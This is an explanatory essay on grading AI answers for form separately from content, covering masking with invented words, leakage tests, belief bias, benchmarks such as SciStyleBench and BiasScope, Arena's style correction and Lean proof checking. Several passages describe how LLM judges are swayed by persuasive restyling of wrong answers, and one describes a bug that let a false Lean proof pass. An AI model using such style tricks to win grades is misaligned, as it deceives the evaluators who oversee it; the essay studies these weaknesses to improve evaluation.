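The grader can see word and sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphs. In a longer answer, it could also see headings, lists and bold type. But it can't see "because" or "therefore", so it can't tell whether the text contains an argument.

An evaluator could also reduce the answer to a list of features: two sentences of 16 and 9 words, one comma, no headings and no lists. Arena's correction for style uses similar features. A program can count them more reliably than a person or an LLM, so at this level the evaluator hardly needs a grader. Counting connectives too would restore a little information about the argument, but a writer can easily add "therefore" where no conclusion follows.

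Speech researchers can hide the words in a recording with a low-pass filter. It removes the higher frequencies that listeners need to recognise words but leaves much of the pitch, rhythm and loudness, so the recording sounds like someone talking in the next room.

For *Surgeons' Tone of Voice* (2002), Nalini Ambady and colleagues took ten-second clips of surgeons talking to patients during routine visits, filtered out the words, and asked raters to judge qualities such as warmth and dominance. Surgeons who sounded more dominant were more likely to have faced malpractice claims. For each step up in rated dominance, the odds of a past claim were 2.74 times as high.

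The study shows that listeners can get useful information from form without understanding any words. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 6.43. The claims also came before the recordings, so being sued may have changed how some surgeons spoke. The raters were judging tone, which the filter preserves. To judge how clearly a surgeon had explained an operation, they would have needed to hear the words. Similarly, layout alone may be enough to judge whether an answer is easy to scan, but not whether it is well argued.

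### Testing whether the mask works

A mask may leave clues that the person who made it doesn't notice. The evaluator can check for these by asking a second reader to guess what is missing from the masked text. Researchers have tested source blinding in much the same way, by asking reviewers to name a paper's author.

For the mildest version of the pasta answer, the reader would have to guess whether the hidden word was "more" or "less". Suppose that the reader makes 100 guesses of this kind, each about a different answer. Someone with no information would get 50 right on average, with a standard error of:

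√(100 × ½ × ½) = 5

A score of 60 or more is at least two standard errors above chance. Luck alone would produce such a score only about 3% of the time, so it suggests a leak. A score of 40 or less is also suspicious, because the reader may have found a real clue and misread it.

The two options must be equally common among the hidden answers. If 70 of the 100 hidden words are "more", a reader can score 70 by always guessing "more". The guesses should also be about 100 separate answers. Ten readers guessing about the same ten answers would provide much less information, because one careless mask could affect ten guesses at once. (Kapetanovic and colleagues took a similar precaution. They ran each judge many times on the same 20 texts, but based their margins of error on the number of texts.)

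The second reader should be at least as capable as the grader. If an LLM will grade, the same LLM should do the guessing, since people may miss clues that it can use. This matters especially for nonsense words, because language models learn by predicting text from its context and so may be unusually good at working out what "florn" means.

A reader may guess the hidden content from clues in the masked text or from prior knowledge. Many people would answer "more" after seeing only the question about pasta, because they already know about cooking at altitude. To separate the two causes, the evaluator can run the test again with the question but without the masked answer. If the reader gets 85 right both times, the information comes from prior knowledge, and further masking will not remove it. If the score rises from 50 to 85 when the reader sees the masked answer, the text contains clues that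 the evaluator may be able to find and delete.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If a mask lets readers guess correctly 55% of the time, they will get 60 or more right in 100 guesses in fewer than one test in five, so the leak will usually go unnoticed. With 1,000 guesses, a typical score would be 550, which is more than three standard errors above chance (the standard error is about 16).

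## What does hiding content distort?

A mask can pass a leakage test and still distort the grade. It removes information that some judgments of form require, and the remaining text is so unusual that graders may misread it or guess at what is missing.

### Qualities that need both form and content

Some qualities that seem to be about form depend on whether the form suits the content. The two sentences in each row of the table differ in one such quality, and the difference disappears when invented words replace the content words.

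| Quality | Good example | Bad example | Masked version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity to a patient | "The kidney filters the blood." | "The nephron filters the plasma." | "The florn grets the vorn." |
| Relevance to a question about wine on a carpet | "Dab it with a cloth." | "Serve it with a steak." | "Grell it with a tull." |
| Sensible order | "Crack the eggs, then whisk them." | "Whisk the eggs, then crack them." | "Dask the pims, then brall them." |
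| Justified certainty | "The sun will certainly rise tomorrow." | "The horse will certainly win tomorrow." | "The sprock will certainly meeve tomorrow." |

A grader who sees only the last column can't tell the good sentence from the bad one, but may score them anyway, perhaps based on a general preference for cautious or confident writing. A grader who dislikes the word "certainly" would mark down the sentence about the sun along with the one about the horse.

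Equal scores for the sun and the horse are correct when the grade covers only form. It would be a mistake to ask a blinded grader whether an answer is relevant or suitably confident, because judging that requires seeing the content.

Hiding less content causes fewer of these problems. If an evaluator hides only the final answer, the grader can still judge whether the vocabulary is clear and the steps are in a sensible order. But the grader can't tell whether "There is no doubt that [hidden]" overstates the evidence.

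Some qualities, such as logical validity, stay the same even when nonsense words replace the meaningful ones. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) includes this example: "All blargs are zimons; All glorps are blargs; Therefore, some zimons are not glorps." The argument is invalid, just like the original version about calculators, machines and computers.

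### Plausibility is evidence

Hiding a claim also hides how likely it was to be true before anyone argued for it. Suppose that a tidy argument appears in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A tidy argument is then twice as common among right answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Bayes' rule says how far this should change someone's opinion:

odds after seeing the argument = odds before × likelihood ratio

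An argument that doubles a claim's odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.67 (odds of 1:1 to 2:1), but raises a probability of 0.01 to only about 0.02 (1:99 to 2:99). A grader who can't see the claim gives the argument the same score in both cases. Anyone who treats that score as the chance that the claim is right will be badly wrong in the second case.

Gu and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of gain in accuracy. They developed it for a system that answers only when it is confident enough, but the arithmetic also applies here:

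gain = p(1 − p)Δ / [a − (1 − p)Δ]

Here p is the probability that an answer is right before the grader sees whether its argument is tidy, a is the share of right answers that have a tidy argument (0.8), and Δ is how much larger that share is than the share of wrong answers that have one (0.4). Seeing a tidy argument raises the probability that the answer is right by 0.17 when p is 0.5 and by 0.01 when p is 0.01. This gain also shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so tidiness is most informative when the answer could easily be right or wrong.

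If a separate check of correctness already takes plausibility into account, showing the form grader the claim would count plausibility twice.

For example, suppose that a claim with a probability of 0.01 passes a test that right answers are 99 times as likely to pass as wrong ones. Its odds rise from 1:99 to 1:1. Suppose also that 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones have untidy arguments. If the claim's argument is tidy, its odds should then double to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. But a form grader who finds the claim incredible may call the same argument untidy. The evaluator will then divide the odds by three and arrive at a probability of 0.25, having counted the claim's initial improbability against it twice.

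Plausibility therefore belongs in the correctness check. LLMs can roughly estimate it. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024) found that GPT-4's plausibility ratings for sentences agreed closely with people's. The ratings were good enough to filter out implausible sentences but not to establish whether two sentences were equally plausible. GPT-4 is an old model, so newer ones may make finer distinctions.

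Double counting can also start in the correctness check, if the checker takes good form as a sign of truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models can mistake validity for truth as well as truth for validity. Adding a model's "validity direction" to its activations could change whether it judged a statement to be true.

Disbelief apparently made Mahoney's reviewers more careful, which is another argument for showing graders the claim. But Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) found little sign of such a benefit in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, which combined 22 studies with 993 participants. On a scale where 0 means people can't tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, the average was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Believable conclusions mainly made people more willing to say "valid",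 whether or not the argument was valid. Hiding the conclusion should remove that bias with little loss of accuracy, at least for syllogisms.

### Unfamiliar text is harder to grade

Masking can also make a grader less competent, because people reason better about familiar situations than abstract ones. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", more people correctly choose "beer" and "16", although the logic is the same.

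*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models of the time on tasks like this. Most people did poorly on every version. The slowest 15% did better than chance, but only with realistic rules. The models also generally did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

Nonsense words had a different effect on syllogisms, where both people and models leaned slightly towards calling the arguments valid. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, leaned strongly towards calling them valid whether or not they were. If used to grade form, these two would have marked masked answers generously, with little regard to their structure.

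Newer models do much better, though unevenly. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 40 syllogisms in ordinary words and in nonsense words. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on both versions 99.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemma 3 27B and 75.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. A changed verdict could come from an error on the nonsense version or from belief bias on the ordinary one. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. Llama 3.2 3B was 92.1% consistent but recognised only 16.2% of the valid arguments.

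Planning problems are a harder test. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 problems that required finding a series of actions to reach a goal, such as delivering packages by truck. They then replaced every meaningful name with a random string and tested the models again.

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
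|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The strongest model lost the least, so the loss may be even smaller for newer models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning when the names were random. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names. That much reasoning might be impractical for an evaluator with thousands of answers to grade.

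The kind of disguise matters too. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on game rules with the names disguised in three ways. Accuracy fell only mildly overall, with random strings doing the least harm and real words with unrelated meanings the most, apparently because those meanings conflicted with the rules. This is a reason to mask an answer with invented words rather than with nonsensical sentences about unrelated subjects such as jazz and carpets.

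Strange wording can be a problem even when the words are real. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrote problems in logically equivalent but less direct ways. Accuracy fell by roughly 20–30% for reasoning models and 45–50% for general-purpose ones. Two undergraduates got nearly everything right in both versions.

These difficulties come from the grader rather than the mask. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* avoided them by passing its abstract syllogisms to a conventional program that applies fixed rules. On English syllogisms, this eliminated the influence of believability on validity judgments. No such program exists for judging whether an essay is well organised. None of these experiments tested graders on essay organisation, so they show that strangeness can harm a grader's judgment but not how much it would change a form score.

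### Graders guess what is missing

A capable grader may be able to work out what masked text says. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, replaced the content words in 150 passages with invented ones and asked GPT-5.1 to translate the results into ordinary English. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the translations' average similarity in meaning was 0.59 to their originals and 0.43 to unrelated passages of the same type.

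The model often recovered some of the meaning but rarely all of it. It scored highest (0.99) on a passage from *Great Expectations*, which it had seen in training. But it also scored 0.92 on part of an unpublished student essay, so memorization can't fully explain the results. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" did not change the average score, even though this hid which words were repeated.

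Two of the findings are a problem for form-only grading. Passages with a higher proportion of function words were easier to translate, but graders need those words to follow the argument. Only models trained to reason at length translated the passages well. These models are also the obvious choice for grading strange text, so an evaluator who picks a model that can grade masked text will probably get one that can also recover the hidden content.

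People can guess too, though less well. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a children's story of about 600 words, with invented words in place of many real ones. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". Nobody chose it without having read the story.

A wrong guess about hidden content can distort a grade as much as a right one. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) masked a passage about American federal law. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered its main point, that federal law overrides state law, but changed the example from labels on medical devices to warnings on cigarettes. A grader with strong views on smoking could react to an argument the author never made.

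In a sports article, the same model turned a player's "seven years of relative mediocrity" into "earlier seasons of steady growth". The original sentence warned readers not to be dazzled by one good year. The warning makes little sense in the translation, so a grader who guessed the same meaning as the model might blame the author for poor logic.

Unmasking a single word can also change a model's guess. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored "Netherlands" to a masked post about whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw, o3's translation was very close to the original, except that it identified the meat as beef.

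The researchers in these experiments asked for a translation, which a form grader would not need to produce, but models sometimes guess the hidden content without being asked. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning test, every name was a random string, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning consistently identified the underlying puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, for four of the eight types of problem. It never did so for the other four. With the names hidden, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, so recognising the puzzle had no obvious effect on its success. We don't yet know whether a guess changes a grade.

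The leakage test can miss this problem because it counts only correct guesses. Suppose half of the hidden conclusions support a new law and half oppose it, but the grader assumes they all support it. The grader is right 50% of the time, no better than chance, so the mask passes the test. Yet the grader's opinion of the law could affect every score. Reviewers in the results-free trial at *Comparative Political Studies* similarly judged papers by the results they expected. An evaluator can look for such assumptions by asking the grader, after each score, what it thought the text was about.

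### Comparing two answers

Evaluators often only want to know which of two answers to the same question is better, and some distortions cancel out in that comparison. If masking lowers every score by half a point, an answer that deserved 4.2 gets 3.7 and falls below a pass mark of 4, but the ranking doesn't change. The tendency to call nonsense arguments valid is also mainly a problem for absolute scores.

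When a judge compares two masked answers, the confusion caused by masking cancels out only if it affects both equally. The mask may hide a larger share of the words in a technical answer than in a plain one. Random mistakes don't cancel out, and a judge that is inconsistent when assessing single arguments will probably be inconsistent when comparing pairs.

When graders can't judge relevance or sensible order, it matters just as much for comparing two answers. If two chatbots answered the same question with the two sets of instructions about eggs, a blinded grader would have to call it a tie.

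Plausibility matters when the answers disagree. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right, and that before reading the arguments we give the first a 90% chance. Its argument is untidy and its rival's is tidy. With the same percentages as before, the chances are:

first answer right: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072

second answer right: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048

The first answer is still more likely to be right, by odds of three to two. A form-only grader would prefer the second, which would be correct as a judgment of form and a mistake only if the evaluator took it to show which answer was right. If both answers reach the same conclusion, the conclusion's plausibility gives no reason to prefer either, and a grader's guess about it should affect both scores in much the same way.

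Pairs of answers with the same conclusion may not need a mask. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two syllogisms together and chose the valid one. Two experiments of this kind found no belief bias. This fits Trippas and colleagues' finding that belief mainly affects people's general willingness to say "valid", because someone who must choose one of two arguments can't accept both. Belief affected choices again when participants could view only one set of premises at a time. An evaluator who compares such answers should therefore show them side by side. However, this evidence comes from people judging short syllogisms and may not hold for LLM judges or longer answers.

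## How can one measure whether form and content are kept apart?

One kind of experiment can test whether masks, instructions and warnings keep form and content apart. An evaluator changes either the form or the content of an answer, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the score changes.

### Rewriting research ideas

Ji and colleagues used this design in SciStyleBench, a test for LLM judges that grade research ideas. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and used a language model to rewrite them, producing 15 versions of each idea, including the original. Some versions change only the style, for example by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others change the content. A "hollow" version removes the supporting substance but keeps a persuasive tone, a "flawed" version contains a logical weakness, and an "enriched" version adds real information.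 The rest include a paraphrase, a version without rhetoric, and mixtures such as a flawed idea in a confident style.

The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) shows how far the score moves when only the style changes:

SBI = average of |[J(styled) − J(plain)] − [J(paraphrase) − J(plain)]|

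Here J is the judge's score, and the average covers all the ideas and criteria. The two J(plain) terms cancel, which leaves a simpler formula:

SBI = average of |J(styled) − J(paraphrase)|

So the plain version, which Ji and colleagues describe as the neutral reference, has no effect on the index.

The index also ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation raises it. A judge that gave each text a 6 or a 7 by coin toss would have an SBI of 0.5 without preferring any style. An evaluator can measure how much of an SBI is noise by having the judge score the same text twice.

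The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) shows whether the judge notices better content, and the Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) shows what happens when content and style conflict:

SRR = share of pairs where J(stronger content) > J(weaker content)

AWR = share of pairs where J(strong content, plain style) > J(weak content, persuasive style)

A good judge of content has a low SBI, a high SRR and a high AWR.

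### How the judges did

Six judges took part. The table shows averages for the four general-purpose ones, which range from the small Qwen3.5-4B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Help with style | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Instruction to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes on the style from a strong LLM | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
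| Notes on the style from a trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

Without help, the judges gave the better content a higher score only about half the time. This is somewhat better than guessing, because a tie counts as a failure. For example, a judge that gave equal scores to 40% of the pairs and ranked 50% correctly would be right on five-sixths of the pairs it scored differently.

The SBI of 0.566 probably overstates the problem too, because it includes the scores for clarity, which moved by 1.185 points on average. Clarity is largely a matter of form, so a judge should change that score when the writing changes. If the five criteria count equally, the other four moved by about 0.41 points on average. The score for feasibility moved by 0.702 points, which is harder to justify, because grander wording doesn't make a research plan easier to carry out.

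The instruction's effects on individual judges were mixed and larger than its average effects. Qwen3.5-27B became better at recognising content (its SRR rose from 0.46 to 0.73) but also more sensitive to style (its SBI rose from 0.28 to 0.46). Qwen3.5-4B got worse on all three measures.

The trained detector is a small model that processes each idea before the judge evaluates it. It outputs the name of the style, an estimate of how far the text departs from neutral, and notes on what the judge should disregard. All four judges became better at recognising content with this output. The average SBI also fell, but only because of the two smallest judges. It rose for the other two, from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B.

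It is a little surprising that notes about style helped the judges so much with content. The notes may have made the judges less distracted, or they may have contained information about the content, because some of the benchmark's categories, such as "hollow" and "confident flaw", describe weak ideas as well as a way of writing. If the detector learned to recognise these categories, it may be less useful on texts that were not written to fit them.

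Such a test also depends on how well the rewriting preserves the content. Two people compared a sample of rewritten ideas with the originals. The paper gives one set of results for 320 pairs and another for 240, but in both, about 93% of the rewritten ideas kept their content. Among the most heavily hyped versions, 87.5% did, so up to one in eight of those changes in score may reflect a real change in content.

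Small changes in score can still affect which ideas get funding or laboratory time. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in their plain versions and again in each of the other styles. On average, changing the style replaced 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

### A judge that gives everything a 6

A low SBI means little by itself. Suppose a judge gives every idea a 6. Its score never changes with the style, so its SBI is a perfect 0. But it also gives a 6 to the hollow and flawed versions, so its SRR and AWR are 0 as well.

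One of the judges, OpenReviewer, came close to this. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to review scientific papers. When Ji and colleagues gave it a list of papers from the idea's field as background, its SBI was 0.078 and its SRR and AWR were exactly 0. They call this score collapse. Telling OpenReviewer to consider the influence of style lowered its SBI to 0.008 and left the other two at 0. Someone who looked only at the SBI would have concluded that the instruction worked.

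A milder loss of discrimination is easier to miss. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received papers related to the specific idea, its SBI fell from 0.487 to 0.202, but its SRR also fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The papers seem to have made its scores more uniform rather than fairer.

An SRR near 0 doesn't always mean that a judge's scores have collapsed. Without background papers, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B had an SRR of 0.02 and an AWR of 0.01, but its SBI was 1.354. Its scores moved a lot, though almost never in favour of the better content.

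### Turning the test around

To test a form-only judge, an evaluator keeps the form fixed and changes the claim:

content bias = average of |J(new claim, same form) − J(old claim, same form)|

This should be close to 0. The two sentences about boiling water that differ only in "lower" and "higher" would make a suitable pair. The gaps that Zahraei and colleagues found between claims and their negations are results of this kind.

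However, changing one word can make a sentence incoherent as well as false. Once the sentence says that water boils at a "higher" temperature, the reason no longer supports the claim, so a judge that marks it down may be responding to the broken argument and not to the falsehood. An evaluator can avoid this by changing all the related details together. For example, "The museum opens at nine, so join the queue by half past eight" and "The museum opens at ten, so join the queue by half past nine" are equally coherent, although at most one of them is true.

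A judge that gives everything a 6 would also pass this test, so the evaluator needs to check that the judge responds to form. Putting the sentences of a clear explanation in a confusing order should lower its score. The evaluator can then pair a well-organised false answer with a badly organised true one. A form-only judge should score the false answer higher, unlike a judge of content.

### Are separate scores really separate?

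Evaluators often ask a judge for several scores at once, such as one for correctness and another for style. These two scores may measure much the same thing, so the style score may not reflect form alone.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined whether LLM judges keep form and content apart on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. Four judges compared each answer with a baseline model's, scoring correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Their prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria.

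For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a correlation above 0.93, where 1 would mean that both criteria put everything in the same order. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because the five scores behave almost like one. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt changed the scores considerably but did not change the models' ranking.

Scores on different criteria can correlate highly even when judges keep the criteria apart, because a strong model may well write answers that are both more accurate and better presented. One would expect at least completeness and conciseness to conflict, but the surest test is to rewrite the answers, as Ji and colleagues did, and see whether a change of style changes the correctness score.

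The five scores were also a poor guide to the overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the verdict from the scores:

verdict = b₀ + b₁·correctness + b₂·completeness + … + b₅·style + error

A more flexible version with squares and products of the scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% when the model reasoned before answering and about 90% when it did not. Much of the variation in these verdicts came from chance or from something the evaluator had not asked about.

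A leaderboard can hide this problem. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, the five criteria appeared to explain almost all the variation. The judges in this study are now old, and newer ones may keep the criteria further apart.

### Tests with known answers

If the evaluator knows the correct grade, the same kind of rewriting can show whether form causes a judge's mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* tidied 72 badly misgraded solutions to math problems by students, and 88.9% of the grades were still off by at least two points.

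The students' solutions were not especially hard for people to grade. When a second person marked 50 of them, the two human marks were identical 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge in the rewriting test, matched the human mark for only 37.7% of the students' solutions, compared with 67.6% of AI-written solutions to the same problems. The rewriting test suggests that the AI solutions' neater presentation explains little of this gap.

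The researchers also classified 64 of Gemini's serious mistakes by likely cause. In 26 cases, the judge and the human marker disagreed about how severely to penalize an error. In 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in the other 18, unconventional layout or skipped steps confused it. Form may therefore have contributed to some mistakes, even if it was not the main cause.

The rewriting test does not show that the judge ignored form, because it measures whether a grade became accurate rather than whether it changed. If a grade was four points too high before the rewriting and two points too high afterwards, form affected it, but the case still counts among the 88.9%.

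In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) restyled only the wrong answers in pairs where the other answer was known to be correct. A language model rewrote each wrong answer to make it more appealing, for instance by presenting its information as new or unusual, while keeping its result wrong. The error rates of seven judges rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

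This method can find biases that nobody has listed. A second model reads the judge's explanations of its mistakes, suggests what may have misled the judge, and adds that feature to other wrong answers to see whether errors increase. But Lai and colleagues used the same test questions to select features and to report results, keeping only the features that raised the error rate. Some of those features will have passed by luck, so the true average effect is probably smaller than 6.9 points.

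### Comparing the remedies

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of reducing bias in five LLM judges. For the test of style, Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Each pair appeared in both orders. Style bias was then:

style bias = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for plain prose

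A judge with no preference would score 0, and one that always chose markdown would score 1. Without any remedy, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. The order of the answers hardly mattered by comparison, since no judge's preference for one position exceeded 0.04 when both answers were identical.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias most consistently, but only partly. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's to 0.49, so both still strongly favoured markdown.

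The remedy that most improved agreement with people did not reliably reduce style bias. It combined step-by-step reasoning with a marking scheme and showed the judge each pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Agreement with people is therefore a poor test of whether a judge separates form from content. Form may influence people too, and a judge can improve in other ways while still favoring bullet points.

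How well a remedy works also depends on the answers being judged. One method is to show the judge each pair in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differ. On ordinary pairs, this slightly raised all five judges' agreement with people. Soumik also tried it on LLMBar, a set of pairs where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. There, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, because some ties replaced correct verdicts.

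These experiments took place between April and June 2025, so they are a better guide to how to compare remedies than to how biased current judges are.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

An evaluator who can't make a judge ignore form can try to remove its effect from the results. Arena's style correction, described earlier, does this for human votes by adding a weight, γ, for each style feature to the Bradley–Terry equation. Suppose that models A and B are equally strong, length is the only feature, γ is 0.3, and A's answer is longer by one unit on the length scale. A wins with probability σ(0.3), or 57%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking would place A above B because of these extra wins, while the corrected ranking accounts for the effect of length and places the models level.

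The table shows the weights that Li and colleagues estimated in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024).

| Features in the equation | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the equation includes all four features, a one-unit lead in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while a one-unit lead in lists raises it to less than 51%.

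The weight for lists is more than three times as large when the equation leaves out length. Answers with more lists are presumably longer, so the weight for lists then includes some of the effect of length. Any weight in the table may similarly include the effect of something nobody measured.

The ranking also depends on which features are corrected for, so there is no single "style-free" ranking. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th before any correction, 14th after a correction for length alone, 8th after one for formatting alone, and 10th after one for both.

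Leaderboards now use the method regularly. The style-corrected ranking was the default view of Arena's text leaderboard in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. The same weights may not suit every task. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary method for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there than in chat.

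### When form is part of the merit

Correcting for loading time is easy to defend, because voters learn nothing about an answer's content from a delay. Correcting for length and structure is harder to defend, since they may be part of what makes an answer good.

Answers that explain each step may be longer, so correcting for length can also remove credit for explaining things well. Adding a measure of explanation to the equation might solve this problem, but analysts can't add every quality that voters might value.

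Tone is also hard to separate from content. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extended the correction to emojis and tone, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the second result reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants an insulting answer. An equation with one weight for a very negative tone makes the same correction whether or not the visitor asked for an insult.

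The correction for tone also relies on a form-only judge. Arena had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each answer and told it to ignore "the inherent positivity or negativity of the conversation content". If the model couldn't fully do this, it might label a cheerful answer about a funeral as less positive than it was, and the weight for tone would include some of the effect of content. An evaluator could check this by having the model label answers written in the same tone about happy and sad subjects.

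An experiment can separate length from merit more reliably than a regression. Soumik had a model pad 50 short answers without adding facts, and separately cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. A judge that simply favors length will choose the longer version in both cases, while a judge of quality will choose it only when the shorter version has lost something useful.

All five judges preferred the thorough answer to the cut one in 88–100% of cases, but they differed on padding. On a scale like the one for style bias, the preference for padded answers was 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Correcting for length would remove a real bias from the first three judges' verdicts, but for the other two it might mostly remove credit for completeness.

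Markdown may have real merit too. To find out, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. This suggests that most of the judges overvalue markdown, although two readers and 30 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The judges preferred markdown most strongly for mathematics and factual questions and least strongly for creative writing. Headings and lists probably help more in a technical answer than in a story, so part of the preference may be justified.

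*Auditing the Judge* (2026) looks for possible biases in cases where an LLM judge and people disagree. It then takes cases where they agree, alters one feature of the text at a time, and measures how far the judge's decisions shift. A regression uses these measurements to remove the feature's effect from later verdicts. Because the researchers changed the feature deliberately, its estimated effect is less likely to include the effect of some unmeasured quality. But the method uses human preferences to decide what counts as a bias, so it may overlook any bias toward form that people and LLM judges share.

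## Does good form show that an answer is right?

In formal mathematics, good form can show that a conclusion is right. A program called a proof checker examines each step without regard to what the symbols mean, and if every step has a permitted form, the conclusion follows from the axioms. In ordinary prose, a tidy argument is at best a sign that the answer is right, and the sign becomes less reliable when an AI writes the argument or when developers train a model to earn high grades.

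### Proofs that a computer can check

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. As Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, each statement must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier statements by one rule:

from A and A ⇒ B, conclude B

The arrow means "if A, then B". The last statement in the list is the theorem.

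The rule works whatever A and B are. If the list already contains "florns gret" and "if florns gret, then vorns brall", a checker will accept "vorns brall", although nobody knows what it means. The checker can safely ignore meaning because if A is true and A implies B, then B must be true too. So if the axioms are true, every later statement is also true.

Lean, a widely used proof checker, has more complicated rules than Hilbert's but relies on the same idea. It judges only form and ignores whether the theorem is believable, unlike the LLM judges that mistook believable conclusions for valid ones. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that mathematicians have formalised for checking by computer. The software can still contain mistakes. *A “proof” of Fermat’s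 Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a false proof through.

Lean can also grade AI systems. In a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, each problem is a conjecture written in Lean's language, and a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which is true.

People still have to judge one matter of content: whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the even number equals 0. In Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers, a subtraction that would give a negative result gives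 0 instead, so 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof rightly passed all six checks, because the altered statement is true, even though it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

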